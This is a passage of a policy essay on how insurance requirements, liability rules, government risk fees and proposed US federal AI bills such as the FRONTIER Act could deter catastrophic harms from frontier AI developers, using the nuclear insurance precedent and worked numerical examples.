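An insurance premium can discourage dangerous releases even if it doesn't reflect a developer's precautions. Trout argues that insurers could base prices on things they can easily check, such as the size of a developer's business and where customers use its models. A developer would then pay more as it expanded its activities.

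Insurers face a different problem when many losses happen at once. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a $1 billion limit and a 1% chance of a full claim each year. It expects to pay $1 billion a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that it pays more than $5 billion in a year is below 0.1%. But if all the customers use the same AI model, one flaw could trigger full claims on every policy at once, and the insurer would face a 1% chance of owing $100 billion.

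A single disaster could also cost more than the whole industry can pay. The spare capital behind all US property and casualty insurance is about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout, so a $1 trillion loss would use up nearly all of it. Insurers will not charge for the part of a loss they cannot pay. Weil accepts that premiums are therefore unlikely to reflect extreme risks. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

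Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers overlooked the risk of terrorism, and many commercial policies covered it at no extra cost. After the attacks caused $32.5 billion in insured losses, insurers excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they know about but can't measure well, and very bad at pricing those they haven't thought of. AI catastrophes are partly in the first group, since insurers have at least heard of the main possibilities.

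### Whether insurers make their customers safer

The Texas drilling rule provides the best evidence that required coverage can reduce harm. Boomhower found that small drillers' environmental records improved after the state made them post bonds. With a bond, a financial company promises to pay the state if a driller fails to clean up, and can then try to recover the money from the driller. The company therefore has good reason to charge a careless or nearly bankrupt driller more, or turn it away.

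But bonding companies could learn from the records of thousands of wells, and a typical Texas bond was small. A $25,000 bond covered a driller with up to ten wells, and a $250,000 bond covered one with 100 or more. A $20 billion AI policy would be 80,000 times as large as the bigger bond, and insurers would have no comparable record to learn from. The study is good evidence that making companies able to pay improves safety, but it does little to show that insurers could price an AI catastrophe.

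Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers are generally effective regulators. In a 2022 article that Trout discusses at length, they describe insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, and others that helped customers avoid liability by complying superficially or hiding information. Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in safety, because after one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium without having paid for the improvement.

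Trout accepts much of this but thinks the problems depend on the type of insurer. Insurers that specialize in one industry know it better, and even Abraham and Schwarcz agree that they can be good at reducing losses. Mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, can also be good at this. An insurer with no competitors keeps more of the benefit from its safety work, and Trout cites studies showing that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

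The liability rule also affects an insurer's incentive to encourage new safeguards. Under negligence, a company that meets the industry's usual standard of care will normally escape liability. A monopoly insurer might then prefer to keep that standard low, because a new safeguard adopted by one customer could make all the others look careless. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to pay for the harm even if its customer had met the standard, so it would have more reason to encourage new safeguards.

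### The nuclear precedent

Most US electric companies refused to build nuclear power plants in the 1950s without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now pays for accidents at large reactors in two layers:

- **Insurance.** The operator of each site must buy $500 million of liability cover. It comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
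- **Payments by the whole industry.** If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $166 million for each of its large reactors, wherever the accident happened. With about 95 reactors, this provides nearly $16 billion.

The operators' liability is capped at about $16.3 billion in total. The Act commits Congress to doing what it considers necessary to compensate victims for damage above that amount, but sets aside no money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last raised the payment per reactor in 2023, and the required insurance rose to its present level in 2024.

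The Act also channels liability to the operator. Victims can still sue the company that built a faulty reactor, but the operator's coverage pays the claim, so insurers don't have to set aside separate capital for every supplier. For the most serious accidents, the Act lets the NRC make operators give up the defense that they were not negligent.

Nuclear insurers also monitor and promote plant safety. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds surcharges when it finds problems. Trout reports that its plant ratings correlate with the NRC's findings and with a private industry safety index. A mutual that also insures the industry requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares advice. Trout describes a case in which a company ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the company's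 board and to the NRC, which led to the firing of two senior executives.

Insurers may also have judged the risk better than the government. A 1981 study of their premiums found that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the actual record. But the 1981 study appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have learned the risk from that accident.

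It is hard to say how much safety the insurers added, because the NRC could also order changes or close a plant. The electric companies had local monopolies and lost little by sharing safety information, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff.

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay for the risk of losses above it. Its size depends on the chance of a very large accident, which nobody knows. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year per reactor after Congress changed the law in 1988, while the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000.

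Capping AI developers' liability at the nuclear level would badly weaken deterrence. If the developer in the running example could never owe more than $16.3 billion, the precaution would save it only $16.3 million in expected damages.

### Trout's two designs for required insurance

Drawing on the nuclear precedent, Trout (2024) proposes that frontier developers bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for what he calls critical AI occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have done so. Exclusive liability means that only the developer would be liable, so insurers could concentrate their capacity on one company instead of also covering its cloud providers and customers. But businesses that deploy AI agents would have less reason to be careful.

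Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If the law sets the cap well above what the company could pay and requires insurance up to the cap, victims can collect more than before. This works for a company with $2 billion but not for one with $200 billion, because commercial insurers can't cover anything close to that amount.

In his December 2025 paper, he asks when insurance makes an industry safer than liability alone would. He first looks for reasons companies take too little care, such as competition or overconfidence, and then asks whether an insurer could correct them. He concludes that insurance has the most potential for rare, large accidents that injure people who are not customers. Companies already have a reason to fix everyday failures, because customers can punish them, but a safeguard against a rare attack on strangers wins a developer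 few sales.

He contrasts two possible laws:

| | The law Trout warns against | The law he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude disasters | Insurers must cover attacks on infrastructure and similar disasters |
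| Insuring through a subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |

The last row concerns captives, which are insurers that cover only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. If the law accepted captives, a company that used one would be promising to pay itself, and no outsider would have a reason to inspect its work.

Insurers are unlikely to offer such a policy voluntarily, so Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies sell the cover jointly, at a higher price. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper.

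The policy limit in his preferred law is small compared with the worst disasters. In the running example, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payment under a $2 billion policy by only $2 million. A correctly priced premium would therefore give the developer almost no incentive to spend $300 million on the precaution, so the insurer would have to require it as a condition of cover.

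An outside insurer with no competitors might require a developer to spend $300 million on precautions that save the insurer $2 million, since the developer would bear the cost and could not go elsewhere. A mutual might be more reluctant, because its members would be spending their own money. They would have other reasons to act, including fear that one company's disaster would ruin the industry's reputation. But on the policy alone, the mutual, which Trout prefers, has less reason to insist on expensive precautions than the outside insurer, which he would use as a threat.

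### Weil's requirement that grows with danger

Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. The notice for his February 2026 talk, Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), describes insurance requirements that "scale with potentially dangerous model capabilities". To use invented figures, a developer might need $1 billion of cover for a model that writes ordinary software and $20 billion for one that can break into power companies' computers. Such a rule could avoid burdening developers of less dangerous models.

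The policies would cover a developer's whole business for a year at a time. The insurer would review the price if the developer began a large training run, published a model's weights or found unexpected abilities. Routine updates would not need a new policy.

This rule would give developers a reason to leave out dangerous abilities that customers don't need, but also a reason not to look for such abilities, unless the law required independent testing. The largest insurance requirements would apply to the most dangerous models, which insurers are least willing to cover. Weil has acknowledged that the largest damages awards could exceed any plausible insurance policy. If the law required more cover than anyone would sell, it would in effect ban the model.

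### The government as insurer of last resort

The government could instead charge developers for the part of a disaster that neither they nor private insurers could pay for. Trout proposes a compulsory program with a fee for each large training run. In the running example, victims of a $1 trillion disaster could collect $200 billion from the developer, and the government would insure the other $800 billion. A fee equal to the government's expected loss would change the developer's costs as follows:

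| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $300 million |
| Expected damages the developer pays | $400 million | $200 million |
| Government fee | $1.6 billion | $800 million |
| Total | $2 billion | $1.3 billion |

The precaution cuts the fee by $800 million, so the developer takes it. Because the developer's total costs equal society's, it also cancels releases whose value is less than the harm they are likely to cause. These incentives don't depend on a near miss happening. The government would collect the fee beforehand, so the fee could cover even human extinction, though for that risk it would be a tax, since nobody would be left to compensate.

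The difficulty is setting the price. In Trout's plan, a government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and people surveyed regularly, including independent experts and the developers themselves, would estimate how likely it was. The developers know the most about their models, but they would pay less if everyone believed the risk was small.

Trout would encourage honest answers with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an opinion and predicts what others will say, and earns more if their opinion is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the group predicts that 20% will call a model dangerous, but 35% do. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so those who called the model dangerous score ln(35/20), or 0.56. The others score ln(65/80), or −0.21.

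The method assumes that your own opinion is evidence of what other people think. If you privately think a model is dangerous, you have reason to expect that more people share this view than the group will predict. Reporting your view honestly is then your best strategy, provided you expect most others to be honest too.

A developer could still gain far more from a lower fee than from a good score. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, but this discards the opinion of the people who know the model best. He would also fine developers that coordinated their answers and reward people who reported the coordination. Even then, the method can only reward people for saying what they believe, and it provides no way to check whether they are right.

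In the running example, the fee does not have to be very accurate to make the precaution worthwhile for the developer. The precaution already saves it $200 million in expected damages, so it needs to save only another $100 million in fees. The experts could underestimate the risk by a factor of eight and the precaution would still pay for itself. Extinction is much harder to price, since a one-in-a-million chance would mean an $80 billion fee, while a one-in-a-billion chance would mean $80 million.

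The fee also has to reflect what each developer does. Trout criticizes the fees nuclear operators paid for government backing because those fees depended on a plant's power output and gave no discount for running it safely. His own proposal could repeat this mistake. He suggests asking experts how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. If the fee depended only on their answer, a developer would pay the same whether or not it took precautions. The survey would also need to cover each developer's safeguards.

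Governments often struggle to charge the full price of a risk. The federal flood insurance program undercharged many homeowners for decades, and in 2017 Congress canceled $16 billion of its debt. AI companies would probably lobby for low fees too. No-fault compensation funds, which Haykel discusses as a way to pay victims quickly, have a similar weakness if every company pays the same levy regardless of its safety record.

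Trout would spend the fees on safety research, favoring projects that several developers supported. Under a rule called quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If one developer gave a project $4 million, the government would add nothing, but if four gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The rule rewards research that helps the whole industry, although developers could cheat by funding each other's projects.

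### Investors and rival developers

Investors, as well as insurance companies, could provide money to cover AI disasters. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest catastrophe bonds, which already help insurers cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive high yearly payments from the developer. If a specified disaster happened, some or all of the investors' money would go toward the damage. Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay investors less.

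The money is in the fund from the start, so it would still be there if the developer went bankrupt. But the amounts are small. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, and those payments equalled 10–14% of the sum invested, the fund would hold about $350–500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion, which is at most 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss. They also admit that a disaster would probably reduce the value of AI shares at the same time, which could put investors off. And it would be hard to define the disaster precisely enough to know when investors should lose their money.

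A proposal published by Lawfare would make frontier developers jointly liable for any damages that one of them could not pay after a catastrophe. This resembles the nuclear industry's shared payments, but with no cap on what each company owes. If the whole industry could raise $1 trillion, victims in the running example could collect in full.

The developer that caused the disaster would still lose only its own $200 billion, so the precaution would still save it only $200 million. But the precaution would cut its rivals' combined expected payments from $1.6 billion to $800 million. They would gain $800 million if they persuaded the developer to spend the $300 million, or $500 million if they paid for the precaution themselves. Nuclear operators had a similar reason to watch each other. AI developers might find it harder to do so, because they would have to show their rivals how their models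 work, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves.

### What insurers cover now

AI developers already carry several kinds of business insurance. Technology errors policies may pay when an agent writes faulty code, and general liability policies may pay when a product causes physical injury. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, according to Weil, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London now cover losses from chatbot mistakes. Trout says brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen so far.

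Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude several kinds of catastrophe: warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer whose model shut down a power grid would probably be uninsured for most of the damage. Policies also limit the payment for each claim, and one mistake that hurts many people may count as a single claim.

Developers rarely publish the size of their policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than a third of a $1 billion loss, the threshold for a catastrophic incident in federal bills.

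Some insurers are also trying to reduce their exposure. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These changes mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they suggest that insurers won't offer much larger policies to the companies that build it unless lawmakers intervene.

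No federal bill discussed so far is known to require such insurance. The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act would make developers liable without any check that they could pay. Weil thinks Congress could add an insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed auditors and federal oversight of the largest developers. If that requirement let developers use captive insurers or buy policies that exclude attacks on infrastructure, the largest companies could comply without any outside insurer taking on the risk of a catastrophe.

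## Liability compared with safety rules set in advance

Congress could also order frontier developers to take the $300 million precaution. The developer in the running example skips it because victims could collect only $200 billion after a $1 trillion disaster. A regulator that finds the precaution missing can fine the company or halt its model before anyone gets hurt, while the company is still solvent. But the regulator has to know which precautions to order.

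### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches by four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage when a company knows more about its risks than a regulator does, because a company that expects to pay for harm will act on what it knows. A regulator with less information may apply one rule to companies that pose very different risks. Suppose one developer's model has a 0.2% chance of causing the $1 trillion loss and another's has a 0.02% chance. The precaution would halve either risk, but only the first developer's risk is large enough to justify the $300 million cost. If a regulator can't tell the two apart and requires the precaution of both, society gains $500 million after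 costs. Under strict liability, society would gain $700 million if both developers could pay in full, because only the first would take the precaution. If each had only $200 billion, neither would take it and society would gain nothing.

Frontier developers know far more about their own models than any agency does. But nobody has good data on the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and a government may know more than a developer about what terrorists can do. An agency that received incident reports from every developer could also notice a pattern that no single company would see.

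Liability also relies on each company's own estimate of the risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) compares this problem to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. Suppose five developers could each release a model worth $1.5 billion that causes $2 billion of expected harm. They estimate the harm at $1 billion, $1.6 billion, $2 billion, $2.4 billion and $3 billion. The average estimate is right, but the developer with the $1 billion estimate releases its model because it expects the harm to be less than the model's value. A safety rule that applied to all five would not depend on that developer's estimate.

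Developers' limited ability to pay damages favors regulation, at least for the largest disasters. So does the chance that they escape suit, since victims may be unable to trace an attack to a model or prove that the model made a difference. Van der Merwe and his co-authors add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair, so a developer might pay less than it could afford.

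Liability usually costs less to run than safety rules, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check careful companies too. No agency could supervise every trip by every driver, for example. But there are only a few frontier developers, so even $100 million a year spent on inspecting them would be small compared with the $1 billion of expected harm that one precaution prevents in the running example. Regulators' mistakes, such as delaying a useful model that was safe, would be a bigger drawback than the spending on inspections.

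For frontier AI, then, knowledge favors liability, while the other three factors favor regulation, though cost does so only weakly. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither system alone reduces risk by the right amount and that using both is generally better. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, suggested that Congress impose more duties in advance where a harm would be hard to contain or remedy, and encourage quick detection and repair where it would not.

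### How much tort law can do

Van der Merwe and his co-authors think regulation should be the main tool. They see tort law as a way to fill the gap until Congress acts and a useful supplement afterwards, because courts can adapt to new technology and are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency. But they think tort law can't deter losses larger than a company can pay. Lawsuits can also take years or decades, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. Courts rely on expert witnesses, and many of the leading experts on frontier models have close ties to the companies that build them.

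Weil replied that tort law should play the central role. He agrees that existing law deters very large harms too weakly, but argues that courts or legislatures could fix this with punitive damages for near misses. He also wants Congress to settle the liability rules early, so that even before any case reaches trial, developers expect to be held liable.

Weil's main objection to regulation is that no set of rules could guarantee safety, because regulators can require safeguards that already work but nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better methods. Weil thinks they would probably adopt the existing safeguards without being required to if they expected to pay for the harm.

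That last claim depends on Weil's proposed reform of punitive damages. Without it, the developer in the running example skips a known precaution. The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages make the reform unlikely to work fully, so the case for requiring known precautions is stronger than Weil suggests. He is more persuasive on safeguards that haven't been discovered yet, because a rule can't list them.

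Weil concedes that liability has other limits. It does little to influence governments, because they may be immune from suit and their officials respond more to politics than to costs. Strong liability might also push development abroad, and US victims could struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few US assets. A treaty under which courts enforced each other's judgments would help, but he doubts one is feasible. Even a developer that faces liability for stolen models may be unable to keep out another country's hackers, so he would accept some security rules along with direct government help.

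Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors Weil was answering, has since become more critical of relying on lawsuits. In 2026 he called tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, because it discourages developers from looking for new risks. He wants the government or neutral experts to have power to investigate and reduce those risks. The 2024 article had suggested correcting the incentive by requiring companies to investigate and document the risks, and letting them use those records as evidence that they were careful.

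### Race pressure between developers

Weil's most important concession is that liability would not cover the harm one developer causes by making another hurry. He imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and begin to catch up, and OpenAI responds by moving faster and taking less care. If OpenAI's next model then causes a disaster, no court would plausibly hold Meta liable. In the running example, a developer that led a rival to skip the precaution would add $1 billion of expected harm and pay for none of it.

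Competition also weakens liability for a developer's own conduct. Suppose two rivals each have $500 billion of reachable assets and are strictly liable, so the precaution saves each of them $500 million in expected damages. It costs $300 million and also delays a release. If only one of them delays, it loses $500 million of profit to the other. Compared with neither taking the precaution, each developer's gain or loss is:

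| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes the precaution | Gains $200 million | Loses $300 million |
| Developer skips it | Gains $500 million | $0 |

Each developer does better by skipping the precaution, whatever the other does, but both would be $200 million better off if both took it. A rule that binds them both would solve the problem. This may help explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for restraint across the whole industry in September 2026, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

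Stronger liability could also keep some racing developers from skipping precautions. If both developers could pay for the whole $1 trillion loss, the precaution would save each of them $1 billion, and each would take it whatever its rival did. But if the first to release stood to gain $1 billion at the other's expense, both would again skip the precaution. A US safety rule is also limited, because it can't stop a foreign competitor from going ahead.

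Lawsuits also do little to fund safety research that everyone can use. Weil points out that once a developer finds a better way to control its models, competitors can copy the idea without paying. He recommends prizes and public funding for such work.

### Federal proposals that act before harm occurs

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these proposals. It defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the AI LEAD Act may not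 cover.

The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Judge Hand's test instead compares the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents. The first release in the running example is worth $5 billion and causes $2 billion of expected harm without the precaution, so it would pass the bill's test even though the precaution is worth taking. The releases worth $1 billion and $500 million would fail the bill's test if they had no other benefits, because each causes $1 billion of expected harm even with the precaution, but both would be allowed under negligence law.

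A developer could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking its framework. If it promised the $300 million precaution and left it out for a year, it could owe up to $365 million, so the fine alone would deter it only if it saw at least an 82% chance of paying that amount. The bill doesn't directly fine a developer just because its verifier finds its safeguards inadequate, although Commerce Department regulations could require corrections.

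The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties don't depend on whether the company could pay for a catastrophe. But an official might hesitate to call a steady 0.2% risk "imminent", so the power would probably work better against a model that had already escaped than against an ordinary release.

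The FRONTIER Act would give victims no new right to sue developers, and it would take away most of their rights to sue verifiers. A licensed verifier would be immune from suits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless victims could show by clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A verifier that missed an obvious danger could lose its license but would probably not owe victims damages.

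The bill would also restrict the federal government's own lawsuits by making the emergency order the only way for federal officials to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress also passed the AI LEAD Act, the US Attorney General might be unable to seek an injunction on that ground unless Congress added a reference to the emergency power.

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Reuters reported. The government might also gain the power to block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. Although "duty of care" is a term from negligence law, Congress could let only the government enforce it. Reuters did not mention private suits. The measure would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks,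 such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, according to Reuters. If those laws included state tort law, victims of a biological attack could lose the claims they have now.

Anthropic's draft bill would require testing, published safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. Only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts. This requirement would protect developers from arbitrary orders but could delay action in an emergency. The government had made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, AFP noted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

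| Proposal | New right to sue developers? | Likely effect on other law |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | Leaves most tort suits alone, protects verifiers and displaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Senate duty of care | Not yet clear | Blocks some state laws on catastrophic risks, possibly including tort law |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | Overrides some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

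### How rules and lawsuits affect each other

A safety law that creates no right to sue can still help victims win, because courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong or conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI LEAD Act would go further, since under the U.S. Senate text a product that doesn't comply with an applicable safety statute or regulation counts as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. Bexis (2025), on a blog about drug and device law, criticizes this as harsher than the European Union's new product liability rules, under which a breach only creates a presumption of a defect.

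Suppose a regulation required the $300 million precaution. Victims would no longer have to prove that the precaution was reasonable, only that the developer's failure to take it caused the harm. If that raised their chance of winning from one in ten to three in four, a developer with $200 billion would save $300 million in expected damages by taking the precaution, up from $40 million. Those savings would equal the precaution's cost, so adding even a small fine for skipping it would make taking it the cheaper choice.

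The FRONTIER Act's rules might not fit this provision neatly, because they mostly regulate developers rather than products. For example, a developer that reported an incident late could argue that its model still complied. A model released in violation of an emergency order would be a much clearer case of noncompliance.

The same rules would give plaintiffs evidence. A published framework would show which dangers the developer foresaw, and an audit might show which safeguards the developer had ignored. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary standards already carry legal force because US courts base negligence on reasonable practice, not merely common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held the owner of two tugs responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but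 Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

However, if developers know that plaintiffs will hold them to their frameworks, they may write vague ones. Minimum standards from the Commerce Department would make that harder. The FRONTIER Act requires such standards but lets the department decide how demanding they should be.

### Safe harbors and preemption

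A company that follows every rule might reasonably object to still facing lawsuits. Juries sometimes make mistakes, and fear of an unpredictable award may discourage useful products. A safe harbor removes this uncertainty by protecting companies that meet set conditions.

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a safe harbor in the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about its model and explain the model's known limits. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. It would apply to few catastrophes. A terrorist attack, for example, would fall outside it because the attacker would not be a professional serving a client. But a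 similar safe harbor for catastrophic harm would let a developer avoid liability by describing a danger without reducing it.

The AI LEAD Act takes the opposite approach, treating compliance only as evidence that a product is not defective. This preserves a reason to do more than the rules require. Suppose the developer in the running example also knows of a $50 million measure that would halve whatever risk remains, but regulators have never heard of it. The developer is strictly liable, victims always win, and they can collect $200 billion:

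| Law | Takes the $300 million precaution? | Takes the $50 million measure? | Remaining expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | No | Yes | $1 billion |
| Rule requiring the precaution, with lawsuits | Yes | Yes | $500 million |
| Rule requiring the precaution, with a full safe harbor | Yes | No | $1 billion |
| Rule requiring only reports, with lawsuits | No | Yes | $1 billion |
| Rule requiring only reports, with a full safe harbor | No | No | $2 billion |

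In the last row, a new federal law could make the public less safe because a developer would file its reports, owe no damages and have no legal reason to take either measure.

Van der Merwe and his co-authors oppose a broad, unconditional liability shield for frontier developers. They are also wary of conditional shields, which could lock in current safety practices while the science is still developing. A partial defense would do less harm. The $50 million measure would still pay for itself if compliance reduced the developer's damages by less than half.

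Federal preemption can have the same effect as a safe harbor if it displaces state tort law without replacing it with something equivalent. An earlier draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would turn the minimum set by current state laws into a federal maximum. Developers might have used the draft's preemption clause to challenge a state version of the ARCH Act, which declares that developing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous.

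The FRONTIER Act is narrower, though its preemption has no expiry date. It blocks new state obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A state could probably still pass the ARCH Act, because making a developer pay for harm falls outside these areas. The FRONTIER Act also preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, which should protect ordinary negligence suits.

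Some doubt remains because the bill blocks any state "requirement" in those areas. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the same word in a law on medical devices included duties under state tort law, so it barred a suit over a catheter that federal regulators had approved. If victims claimed that a developer should have warned the public about a dangerous test result, the developer could argue that disclosure is now a federal matter. The victims would answer that the duty to warn applies to every industry. They probably have the better argument, but the litigation could take years.

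Arnold urged Congress to avoid such disputes with a savings clause, a statement that federal law leaves state remedies in place. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause for tort suits, and even a savings clause may not be enough to protect them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a crash claimed that her car should have had an airbag. Under federal law, meeting federal safety standards did not exempt a company from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still barred her suit, because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices and her claim would have removed that choice. Many AI rules would also let developers choose their own safeguards, so a savings clause should state that the rules are a minimum and that a jury may find them insufficient. By early December 2026, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal AI rules should displace state ones,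 according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).
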